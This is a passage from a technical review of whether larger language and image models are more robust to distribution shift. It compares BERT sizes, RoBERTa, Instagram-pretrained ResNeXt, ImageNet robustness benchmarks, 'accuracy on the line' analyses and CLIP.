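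Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence drops when it meets text of an unfamiliar kind. They took sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, ran them on texts from five other sources, such as newsgroup posts, and flagged texts that received low confidence. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts, 33.0% of ordinary film reviews were wrongly flagged with BERT Base and 30.5% with BERT Large. The larger model did slightly better, but a model can be good at detecting unfamiliar text and still mislabel it.

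### Five sizes compared at equal accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested size more thoroughly, although they were mainly interested in models that need few labelled examples. Earlier work on image classification and question answering had suggested that such models are also more robust. The proposed reason is that a model learns a dataset's quirks from its labelled examples. In SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs for the inference task, the word "cat" happens to predict the label "contradiction", and a model cannot learn this if none of its fine-tuning examples contain "cat". Larger models need fewer examples to reach a given accuracy, so if this is right, they should be more robust too.

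To test this, they compared models at equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy. They fine-tuned each model many times on subsets of the training data, from small to large, and plotted out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against ID accuracy to get a curve for each model. A model has higher effective robustness than another if its curve is higher at the same ID accuracy. They tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for every model and amount of data, and kept the version with the best ID score.

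The five BERT models were Tiny (2 layers), Small (4), Medium (8), Base (12) and Large (24). The width of the layers, meaning how many numbers represent each piece of text inside the network, grew from 128 in Tiny to 1,024 in Large. Liu and colleagues used 14 datasets across three tasks:

- For inference, they trained on MNLI or SNLI and tested on the other one and on MedNLI, which comes from the clinical domain. They also used HANS, the test set that exposes reliance on word overlap.
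- For sentiment, they trained on IMDb or SST-2 and tested on the other one and on Amazon reviews of films and television.
- For question answering, the model has to mark the answer in a given passage. They trained on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, or on NaturalQuestions. The test sets included biomedical questions (BioASQ), trivia (TriviaQA) and four newer sets in the style of SQuAD, with passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews.

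On every task, larger models needed fewer labelled examples to reach a given ID score. They had clearly higher average robustness only in sentiment analysis. In inference and question answering, their average OOD scores were about what their ID scores predicted. A larger model was still the better choice for shifted data on those two tasks, but only because it was better at the task in general.

The sentiment result is a real exception to the 2020 finding, but Hendrycks and colleagues saw no sign of it. BERT Base and BERT Large both lost 4.3 points from IMDb to SST-2. They may have missed the exception partly because they tested only the step from Base to Large. Liu and colleagues found that this step brought no gain in effective robustness until ID accuracy on IMDb reached about 92%. They suspect that the BERT Large models below that level were unstable because they had learned from fewer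 than 1,000 examples. The two studies also used different measures of robustness.

### Short reviews and long ones

One pair of sentiment datasets went against the average result. When Liu and colleagues trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, larger models gained accuracy on SST-2 but not on IMDb, so their effective robustness fell. They attribute this to length, since an SST-2 example is a single sentence while an IMDb review runs to a paragraph or more. A model trained only on single sentences has to generalize to much longer texts, and larger models are apparently no better at this. The problem does not arise when models train on long reviews and are tested on short ones.

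This explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not isolate length, for example by cutting the IMDb reviews down to a sentence or two. The reviews also differ in who wrote them. The 2020 comparison used the same pair of datasets, and BERT Large lost 5.3 points there while BERT Base lost 4.4. One of the clearer cases against larger models in that study may therefore reflect a difficulty specific to these two datasets.

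### More pretraining text and prompts

Liu and colleagues made the same comparison for two other changes that reduce the need for labelled examples. First they compared RoBERTa models that differ only in the amount of pretraining text. More text improved average robustness in sentiment analysis and also in inference, where a larger model did not. It did not improve average robustness in question answering, though it did help models trained on SQuAD on one test set, the biomedical questions in BioASQ.

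They also tried prompt-based fine-tuning on BERT Base, rewriting each example as a sentence with a gap so that the model could use what it had learned about filling gaps in pretraining. This raised average robustness when labelled examples were scarce, but the advantage disappeared by about 1,000 examples in natural language inference and about 130 in sentiment analysis. Models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI showed no gain in robustness.

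Zero-shot use was a stricter test of the idea because it involves no labelled examples. Liu and colleagues tested BERT Base and text-davinci-001, a much larger model from the GPT-3 series, zero-shot. The results were on or below the curve for prompt-based fine-tuning, so avoiding labelled data did not by itself make a model more robust than its accuracy predicted.

The largest model in their size comparison, BERT Large, has well under half the parameters of the largest image network that Djolonga and colleagues tested. All three tasks involve choosing a label or marking a passage, so the results may not carry over to writing tasks such as summarising.

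### Models of up to 13 billion parameters

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) studied a wider range of models in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They fine-tuned 19 models from five families (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5), with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested a few others by prompting. For their tests, they reviewed 177 computational linguistics papers from 2020 to 2022 and selected 101 pairs of training and test sets. They ran each model with three random seeds, except those too large for a single graphics processor.

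Their question was whether current models are robust enough, which is different from whether larger ones are more robust than smaller ones. For the out-of-distribution tests, they therefore report only the model with the smallest gap on each combination. Some examples:

| Training set → test set | Model with the smallest gap | Parameters | ID → OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | T5-11B | 11.3 billion | 96.0 → 95.3 |
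| IMDb → SST-2 | DeBERTa-v3-Base | 184 million | 91.4 → 91.1 |
| MNLI → SNLI | T5-11B | 11.3 billion | 91.5 → 90.2 |
| MNLI → DNLI (dialogue) | GPT-2 | 124 million | 81.7 → 66.9 |
| SQuAD → NewsQA | OPT-13B | 12.8 billion | 91.3 → 66.5 |
| QQP → PAWS-QQP | T5-11B | 11.3 billion | 92.1 → 50.8 |

QQP consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether the questions in each pair mean the same thing. PAWS-QQP contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order.

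On 14 of the combinations, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points under the shift. A small model did this in most of these cases, so a large one was not necessary. All 19 models lost at least 24.8 points on NewsQA and 41.3 on PAWS-QQP, so 13 billion parameters were not sufficient there. The combinations between these extremes provide little evidence about the effect of size, because picking the model with the smallest gap can favour a weak one. For example, GPT-2 had the smallest gap on dialogue partly because its in-distribution accuracy was about 10 points below that of T5-11B.

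In the first row of the table, T5-11B lost only 0.7 points from SST-2 to IMDb. This is relevant to the explanation based on length, because it shows that a model trained on short reviews can handle long ones. T5-11B's size may not be the reason, though, because the T5 models had also trained on a mixture of tasks before Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned them.

Gupta and colleagues looked separately at how models with at least 85% ID accuracy did on challenge sets, which researchers write to expose particular weaknesses. Models of many sizes did well on one inference set, Breaking NLI, but the best score on the hardest part of another, ANLI, was 49.6%. On HANS, the best score was 98.9% on pairs that merely share their words, but 70.3% on pairs where the second sentence appears word for word inside the first, as in "The boy beside the teacher laughed" and "The teacher laughed".

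Changing the labelled data reduced that last weakness more than any increase in size did. After Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, a newer, higher-quality inference dataset, it scored 97.8% on the same part of HANS. It was still weak on the hardest part of ANLI, where it scored 52.7%.

### Simple tests of basic skills

CheckList, a method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, works like the small tests programmers write for software. Each test covers one skill with many simple examples. QQP has 53 of these tests. In one, the model must label "Is Adam Ward a historian?" and "Is Adam Ward an aspiring historian?" as different questions. Another checks that a typing error does not change the model's answer.

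All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary QQP test, but their CheckList accuracy was much lower and more varied, with the smallest OPT model scoring only 51%. The table shows how the best model of each family did on the 53 tests. The last column gives the share of tests on which accuracy fell by at least 10% at least once from one model size to the next within the family.

| Model | Parameters | Tests with at least 95% accuracy | Tests below 60% | Tests with a large fall |
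|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 45% | 28% | 2% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 435 million | 45% | 23% | 2% |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.6 billion | 26% | 36% | 19% |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | 34% | 32% | 38% |
| T5-11B | 11.3 billion | 45% | 15% | 23% |

T5-11B failed badly on the fewest tests, but RoBERTa-Large, with about a thirtieth of the parameters, passed just as many at the 95% level. The last column exaggerates the difference between families because RoBERTa and DeBERTa come in only two sizes here, so their accuracy could fall at only one step, while the other families have four to six sizes.

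Within model families, CheckList accuracy generally rose with size, then levelled off well below the level expected on such simple questions. The newer Llama-2-13B and Tülu-2-13B did no better than T5-11B after fine-tuning on QQP. On seven of the tests, no model scored above 60%. One of them requires telling "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?" from "Is Adam beating Elizabeth?".

These results count partly against the 2020 claim. Every model had high accuracy on the ordinary QQP test, but larger models tended to do better on the CheckList examples, so size brought some benefit that the ordinary test did not reveal. The benefit was irregular and showed little sign of continuing within the range that Gupta and colleagues tested. They did not test models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

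Gupta and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which an expert makes small edits to a test example that often change the correct answer. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every version right. Flan-T5-11B, a T5 model further trained on instructions, was consistent much less often than it was correct on the original examples, and Llama-2-13B and Tülu-2-13B were even less consistent on average. Gupta and colleagues cite contrast sets among their reasons for concluding that scaling alone does not make models adequately robust. But they did not run smaller versions of these three models, and the 2020 results they used for comparison came from models that differed in much more than size.

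## The view that the difference lies in the measure

The 2020 claim about BERT and ALBERT is about the generalization gap, so a larger model can do better on both the training source and the shifted data and still count as no more robust. On this view, much of the contrast between images and text comes from measuring robustness by the gap.

### The published scores reworked

Hendrycks and colleagues saw noticeable drops in performance on three groups of text data: sentence similarity (STS-B), news questions (ReCoRD) and film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb). These give eight pairs of sources. The table shows how many points the larger model gained over the smaller one. It also includes two image comparisons from *The Many Faces of Robustness* for contrast.

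| Comparison | Gain on the training source | Gain on the shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| **BERT Base → BERT Large** | | |
| SST-2 → IMDb | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Images → MSRvid | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| MSRvid → Images | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Headlines → MSRpar | +1.3 | −6.3 |
| MSRpar → Headlines | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| CNN → Daily Mail | +14.0 | +13.1 |
| Daily Mail → CNN | +13.0 | +13.7 |
| **ResNet-50 → ResNet-152** | | |
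| ImageNet-R (renditions) | +1.1 | +5.2 |
| DeepFashion Remixed (average) | +2.4 | +2.0 |

BERT Large has the higher score on the shifted data in six of the eight text pairs, but it lost at least as many points as BERT Base in all seven pairs where scores fell. In the first ReCoRD pair, BERT Large correctly answered 13 more questions in every hundred from the unfamiliar newspaper, but its gap was 0.8 points wider, so it was slightly less robust by this measure.

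DeepFashion Remixed shows the same pattern with images. ResNet-152 beat ResNet-50 on all eight shifted test sets, but its lead was larger than its in-distribution lead on only two. Dividing each model's loss by its in-distribution score makes the larger model look more robust instead of less, both here and on the first ReCoRD pair. ResNet-152 lost 28.6% of its score on the clothing pictures and ResNet-50 lost 29.0%, while BERT Large lost 11% of its score on the Daily Mail and BERT Base lost 12%.

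On ImageNet-R, ResNet-152's gain over ResNet-50 was almost five times as large on renditions as on photographs, but part of that difference follows from the two networks' accuracy on photographs. The shift to renditions divided ResNet-50's odds of a correct answer by 20.6 and ResNet-152's by 19.5. If it had divided both by 20.6, ResNet-152 would have scored 39.9% on renditions instead of 41.3%. The accuracy gap between photographs and renditions was 4.1 points smaller for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-50. By this calculation, ResNet-152's higher accuracy on photographs accounts for 2.7 of those points but not the other 1.4.

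The same calculation works for the four text pairs scored by the share of correct answers. BERT Large scored 1.7 points below the equal-odds figure from SST-2 to IMDb, 0.6 below from IMDb to SST-2, and 1.4 below from CNN to the Daily Mail, but 0.9 above from the Daily Mail to CNN. Changing the measure therefore shrinks the contrast between images and text but does not remove it. Two news-similarity pairs are also a problem for this view, because BERT Large did worse than the smaller model on their shifted data by any measure.

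### Small gaps and noisy scores

Most of the text gaps are so small that a larger model could show little advantage. ResNet-152 removed about 7%, or 4 points, of ResNet-50's 56-point gap on ImageNet-R. Removing 7% of the 4.3-point gap from IMDb to SST-2 would gain 0.3 points. Even a model that closed that gap completely would gain only about as much as ResNet-152 did.

An improvement of 0.3 points is very hard to detect. At 88% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for a test of 1,000 examples is about ±2 points, and it takes roughly 45,000 examples to shrink it to ±0.3. Hendrycks and colleagues do not give their test set sizes, but 175 of their 176 Yelp scores are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be if each test used 500 reviews. In that case, each score is uncertain by about ±2.5 points, and the average losses of 0.8 points for BERT Base and 0.9 for BERT Large are too close to rank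 the two models. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, so each score is uncertain by about half a point, far less than the 5.2-point gain.

Such confidence intervals account only for the choice of test examples. Variation between fine-tuning runs, which the BERT study did not measure, adds to the uncertainty. Because noise can hide or produce small differences, it weakens the evidence that size has no effect, but it does not show that size helps. The 7.6-point difference between the two BERT models on one news pair may be too large for test-set noise alone to explain, though a bad fine-tuning run could have caused it.

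### Image models along a line

Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy predicts, so it is the natural measure for testing this view. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. 78 ordinary models set the baseline, and the others included models that used a method meant to improve robustness and models trained on much more data.

The baseline fits some natural shifts very well. The share of variation it explains, $r^2$, is 1.00 to two decimals for ImageNetV2, a repeat of the ImageNet test set, and 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings. For two sets of video frames, it is between 0.83 and 0.95. Taori and colleagues conclude that changing a model's architecture improves robustness little beyond what the gain in ordinary accuracy predicts.

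They did not analyse size separately, but their list of results makes this possible. The table lists the models in each family from smallest to largest. The corruption column gives the average over 38 kinds of image damage, including those in ImageNet-C.

| Family | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101, 152 | 69.8, 73.3, 76.1, 77.4, 78.3 | 0.5, 0.1, −0.8, 0.0, 0.3 | 35.0, 40.5, 41.6, 46.1, 47.8 |
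| EfficientNet-b0 to b5 | 76.5, 77.9, 78.9, 80.2, 82.2, 83.1 | −0.8, −0.2, −0.4, −0.5, −0.6, 0.2 | 43.8, 47.1, 50.1, 53.3, 57.2, 60.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram, four widths | 82.7, 84.2, 85.1, 85.4 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.3 | 60.8, 63.2, 64.8, 65.5 |

On ImageNetV2, increasing size moves models along the line rather than above it. Effective robustness rises by about one point from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, but four plain ResNet-50s from different sources in the collection vary by as much, from −0.8 to 0.3. The Instagram models are above the line at every width, and the widest is closest to it.

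The study also affects how to interpret results on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute this change in slope to the use of ResNet-50 to select the photographs. Much of the large networks' advantage on ImageNet-A may therefore be what their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet predicts.

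### The same models with a wider gap and a narrower one

Text has lines of this kind too. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 models that other teams had submitted to the public SQuAD leaderboard. They built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, using passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. They followed the original SQuAD procedure so that only the source of the passages changed. They scored the models by F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and a correct one.

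The models' scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. People who answered about 1,000 questions from each set lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the new passages were not much harder in themselves. On each new set, the models' scores rose roughly in a straight line with their SQuAD scores, but the slope varied. Each extra point on SQuAD came with about 0.92 points on the new Wikipedia set, 1.02 on the New York Times, 1.19 on Reddit and 1.36 on Amazon.

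Better models have smaller gaps when the slope is above 1 and larger gaps when it is below 1. BiDAF is an older network without BERT-style pretraining, ELMo adds pretrained word representations to it, and XLNet is a pretrained Transformer that followed BERT.

| Model | SQuAD | New Wikipedia set (gap) | Amazon set (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 (0.7) | 56.2 (21.0) |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 (2.1) | 69.2 (16.7) |
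| BERT Large | 92.7 | 90.8 (1.9) | 80.8 (11.9) |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 (2.7) | 85.7 (9.2) |

From BiDAF to XLNet-123, the gap almost quadruples on Wikipedia and shrinks by more than half on Amazon. These models differ in much more than size, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. But a larger model that gained 3 points on SQuAD and stayed on the lines would gain about 4.1 points on Amazon and 2.8 on Wikipedia. It would look more robust on Amazon and less robust on Wikipedia only because it was better at the task. Liu and colleagues later included all four of these sets when they compared BERT models at equal ID scores, and found that size brought no average benefit in question answering.

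The study also indicates how noisy such comparisons are. The new Wikipedia set had nearly 8,000 questions, and the typical confidence interval on it was ±0.6 points. Two versions of XLNet scored almost the same on SQuAD (95.1 and 94.9) but 4 points apart on Amazon (81.7 and 85.7). That gap is larger than most of the differences between BERT Base and BERT Large.

### Why a line appears, and when it fails

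In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and varied size directly, along with other training settings. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected counterpart, changing the size moved models along the line relating accuracy on the two datasets without altering the fit ($R^2 = 0.99$). They got the same result on satellite photographs, foggy pictures and computer-generated objects.

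They offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose that examples of two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, scatter around the points $y\mu$ with noise of size $\sigma$ in each of *d* directions. A linear classifier, described by a direction $\theta$ of length 1, then has ID accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Let the shift multiply the distance between the classes by $\alpha$, multiply the noise by $\gamma$, and push the class centres by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting the new centre and noise gives

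$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero. Every classifier that learned nothing about $\Delta$ in training is therefore near a single line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Two such classifiers that reach the same ID accuracy in different ways have almost equal OOD accuracy. Pretraining on data that carry information about $\Delta$ could put a model above the line, which is one possible explanation for CLIP's position there.

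The model also predicts an exception. If the original noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and the shift adds equal noise in all of them, classifiers with the same ID accuracy can lose different amounts of accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line explained 44% of the variation between models when the noise was equal in every direction, and 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

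Two other exceptions to the linear trend come from practical tasks. The trend did not hold for tumour detection in slides from a new hospital, even when each model was averaged over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced the scatter but did not eliminate it. The trend was also irregular for one way of splitting a collection of wildlife photographs into training and test sets.

Later work found that ID and OOD accuracy can be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when noisy training data is combined with many features that are irrelevant to the task. It also proves conditions under which a linear classifier must have large OOD error. Spurious correlations can have the same effect when a simple shortcut overshadows a more complex real signal. In such settings, a larger model with higher ID accuracy could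 be expected to do worse on shifted data. BERT Large fits this pattern on the news pair, where it gained 1.3 points in-distribution and lost 6.3 out-of-distribution, but a single comparison cannot identify the cause.

### The dispute over synthetic and natural shifts

If scale improves accuracy on natural shifts only as much as standard accuracy predicts, the case that larger image models are more robust depends heavily on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions are synthetic. Taori and colleagues doubted that robustness to synthetic corruptions is a good predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Among models that used robustness methods or extra training data, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness to natural shifts was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet, but 0.61 and 0.52 for the two sets of video frames.

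Hendrycks and colleagues replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* with new natural test sets. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger models, also helped on their naturally blurry photographs. Data augmentation with AugMix and DeepAugment also helped on ImageNet-R, which they took as clear evidence that such methods can help with natural shifts. They also questioned how strong the evidence from ImageNetV2 is, citing an estimate that correcting a statistical bias in its construction reduces the usual drop from 11–14% to 3.6%.

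The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. Taori and colleagues also tested the augmented ResNet-50 and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 58.3%, against 41.6% for the plain version, but on ImageNetV2 its effective robustness was −0.1, practically on the line. A method can therefore help greatly with noise, blur and changes of style without helping on a fresh sample of ordinary photographs. The category "natural" includes both the renditions and the fresh sample, so it is too broad to predict which methods will work.

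### Gains that clean accuracy does not predict

The main objection to the view that the measure explains everything is based on corrupted images. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that larger models improve on ImageNet-C far more than their clean accuracy predicts. The table uses figures published by Taori and colleagues to check this claim. It compares each larger network's actual accuracy on corrupted images with the accuracy it would have if corruption had cut its odds of a correct answer by the same factor as the smaller network's.

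| Smaller → larger network | Expected at equal loss of odds | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-152 | 44.6% | 47.8% | +3.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-161 | 47.2% | 49.4% | +2.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 → ResNeXt-101 | 48.1% | 49.7% | +1.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 → EfficientNet-b5 | 54.1% | 60.3% | +6.2 |
| VGG-11 → VGG-16 | 31.2% | 31.3% | +0.1 |
| Instagram ResNeXt-101, narrowest → widest | 65.6% | 65.5% | −0.1 |

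Four of the six families beat the expected figure by at least 1.6 points, while the VGG and Instagram families were within 0.1 points of it. Unlike on ImageNetV2, the ResNet difference is much larger than the variation between separately trained networks. The four plain ResNet-50s scored between 41.6% and 42.1% on corrupted images. Another ResNet-50, which its developers had adjusted for a different image resolution, scored slightly higher than ResNet-152 on clean images (79.0%) but 4.6 points lower on corrupted ones (43.3%). Higher clean accuracy alone evidently does not make a smaller network as resistant to corruption as ResNet-152.

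The size of the excess depends on the baseline. Equal loss of odds is a line of slope 1 on the logit scale. The slope between AlexNet and EfficientNet-b5 in the same data is about 1.3, and using it would cut the ResNet excess from 3.2 to 2.3 points. Starting the comparison from ResNet-34 with the original baseline leaves an excess of only 0.6 points, though ResNet-34 has a simpler type of block than the deeper versions. Resolution may also explain part of the EfficientNet result, because the larger versions use larger input images.

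Even so, larger image models still do better on corrupted images after adjustment for clean accuracy, while the BERT results show no similar advantage from size under the same adjustment. However, the text study did not include corrupted text, so it did not test larger language models on the kind of shift where larger image models have their clearest advantage.

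## The view that pretraining data matters more than model size

On several natural shifts, larger models are only as accurate out of distribution as their in-distribution accuracy predicts. Most of the models that do far better than predicted were trained on much larger or more varied data. This suggests that robustness depends on pretraining data, for text as well as for images. On this view, BERT Large was no more robust than BERT Base because both were trained on the same text.

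### RoBERTa and BERT Large

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found a benefit from more pretraining data but none from larger model size. They tested RoBERTa Large, which was trained on more text than BERT Large. The table gives the change in score from the training source to the test source.

| Training source → test source | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
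| STS-B: Images → MSRvid | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| STS-B: MSRvid → Images | −7.1 | −4.6 |
| STS-B: Headlines → MSRpar | −24.7 | −15.8 |
| STS-B: MSRpar → Headlines | −9.9 | −2.9 |
| ReCoRD: CNN → Daily Mail | −7.4 | +0.7 |
| ReCoRD: Daily Mail → CNN | +4.3 | 0.0 |

RoBERTa did better in all seven rows where BERT Large lost points. BERT Large gained points in the last row, mostly because the CNN questions are easier. On the same questions, BERT Large scored about 1.5 points lower on average when trained on the other news outlet, while RoBERTa scored no lower.

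RoBERTa also had higher in-distribution scores, which could explain part of its advantage. The equal-odds calculation from the previous section can test this for the four pairs scored by the share of correct answers. If each shift had cut RoBERTa's odds of a correct answer by the same factor as BERT Large's, RoBERTa would have scored 91.8% on IMDb and 90.8% on SST-2, but it scored 92.8% and 91.0%. On ReCoRD, it scored 7.6 points above the expected figure in one direction and 3.5 below in the other. More data therefore gave a modest advantage beyond what higher in-distribution accuracy would explain, whereas BERT Large scored below the figure expected from BERT Base on three of the four pairs.

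RoBERTa's advantage did not extend to every test. On Yelp, RoBERTa and BERT Large both lost an average of 0.9 points when the cuisine changed. RoBERTa was worse than BERT Large at telling unfamiliar text from ordinary film reviews. It wrongly flagged 43.0% of the reviews as unfamiliar, while BERT Large wrongly flagged 30.5%.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the amount of pretraining data as one of the largest differences between the two models, so the models also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues later varied only the amount of text and saw average gains in sentiment analysis and inference but not in question answering.

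The text added to RoBERTa's pretraining data included a large collection of news articles, and RoBERTa's three largest advantages over BERT Large in the table are all on news. RoBERTa may have lost less on those tests partly because they were more similar to its pretraining data.

### The objection from GloVe

Hendrycks and colleagues point out a problem with explaining robustness by the quantity of pretraining data. GloVe's word representations were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens, and BERT on roughly 3 billion. Yet when the test changed from image captions to video captions, an LSTM using GloVe lost 36.7 points and BERT Base lost 2.3.

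This rules out a simple count of tokens as the explanation, but more text may still help a given type of model. A larger corpus can improve only the parts of a model that learn from it. GloVe supplies one fixed list of numbers per word, so the LSTM still has to learn how words combine into sentences, mostly from the labelled examples in the training source. In BERT, pretraining adjusts every layer, including those that combine words.

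Hendrycks and colleagues suggest two other partial explanations: the diversity of the pretraining data and self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting hidden words. They did not test either separately.

### A billion Instagram pictures

The comparison is cleaner in vision, where the same network exists with and without extra pretraining data. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested five versions of ResNeXt-101. One was trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Facebook pretrained the other four on about a billion Instagram images, using hashtags as rough labels, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The narrowest of these four has the same architecture as the ImageNet-only model.

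| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 79.3% | 10.2% | 66.6 | 91.1 | 46.1% |
| Instagram, same width | 82.2% | 45.4% | 51.7 | 65.6 | 38.8% |
| Instagram, 2 times as wide | 84.2% | 53.1% | 48.8 | 65.0 | 32.7% |
| Instagram, 4 times as wide | 85.1% | 58.1% | 47.0 | 63.8 | 29.7% |
| Instagram, 6 times as wide | 85.4% | 61.0% | 45.7 | 61.8 | 27.8% |

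The widths refer to the channels inside each block. The flip rate, from ImageNet-P, measures how often the answer changes between nearly identical frames.

The main result, a rise in ImageNet-A accuracy from 10.2% to 61.0%, combines the effects of two changes. Instagram data raised accuracy by 35.2 points with the architecture fixed, and wider networks added another 15.6 with the data fixed. On corrupted images, the data lowered mCE by 14.9 points and the extra width lowered it by 6.0. The data accounted for an even larger share of the fall in relative mCE, which tracks the accuracy lost to corruption (25.5 points, against 3.8 from width). Only the flip rate fell more with the extra width, by 11.0 points compared with 7.3 from the new data.

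These shares depend on how far each factor changed. The number of pictures rose almost 800-fold and the number of parameters about ninefold, from 88 million to 829 million. The average gain on ImageNet-A per doubling is about 3.7 points for data and 4.8 for parameters. That calculation is crude, since the Instagram pictures also differ from ImageNet in content and labels, but it shows that the larger total effect of data doesn't make size unimportant.

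However, greater accuracy on ordinary pictures could explain the gain from width. Among the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, once a model was more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The widest Instagram model beats the narrowest by 3.2 points on ImageNet. At that rate, it should gain at least 26 points on ImageNet-A, but it gained only 15.6. The relation may well flatten at higher accuracy, but these results show no sign that extra width raised effective robustness. The equal-odds calculation on corrupted pictures gave a similar result for these models, with a difference of 0.1 points.

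Training on a billion Instagram pictures made the networks rely more on shape, but still far less than people do. Orhan tested them on images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 25.9% matched the shape for the ImageNet-only model and 39.1% did for the same architecture with Instagram data. The widest model reached 42.8%, compared with 95.9% for people.

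### Pretraining pictures that resemble the test

Instagram data has a similarly large effect on ImageNet-R results, which also show why the effect is hard to interpret. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues compared three ways of training the same ResNeXt-101, one of which used ImageNet pictures altered with AugMix and DeepAugment.

| Training | ImageNet error | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-A accuracy | mCE |
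|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.7% | 57.5% | 10.2% | 66.7 |
| ImageNet with augmentation | 20.1% | 47.9% | 11.5% | 44.5 |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 17.8% | 24.2% | 45.4% | 51.7 |

Pretraining on Instagram images cut the error on renditions by 33.3 points. The gap between that error and the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes fell from 51.3 to 20.1 points. Enlarging a ResNet from 50 to 152 layers narrowed its gap by only 4.1 points.

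But people post paintings, toys and cartoons on Instagram, whereas ImageNet's annotators were told to leave such pictures out. Hendrycks and colleagues had no access to the Instagram training pictures, so they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was out-of-distribution for the models trained on them.

ImageNet-21k, the larger ImageNet with about 14 million labelled pictures, allows a better-controlled comparison. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on it lowered the error on renditions only from 63.9% to 62.8%, and the gap only from 56.0 to 55.8 points. This shows that ten times as much labelled data can leave robustness to a change of style almost unchanged. It does not prove that the renditions on Instagram made the difference, because the Instagram set is also about 70 times as large as ImageNet-21k.

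Augmentation is another reason to look at the kind of data rather than the amount. On corrupted images, the augmented network beat the Instagram one, with an mCE of 44.5 against 51.7, using about a thousandth as many labelled images. The augmentations excluded ImageNet-C's corruptions but varied texture and fine detail. They helped far less on renditions and added only 1.3 points on ImageNet-A.

### CLIP without its captions

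CLIP revived the case for data because it was more robust on many natural shifts at once. In its developers' zero-shot tests on seven of these shifts, CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. This advantage mostly disappears when researchers adapt CLIP to ImageNet, so broad pretraining data are not enough by themselves.

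CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet models in several ways, any of which might have caused the improvement. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of five: the number of training pictures, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of sentences at test time, and the contrastive training method. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar representations to things that belong together, such as a picture and its caption, and different representations to things that do not. The researchers left out model size because CLIP's developers had already found that it did not affect effective robustness.

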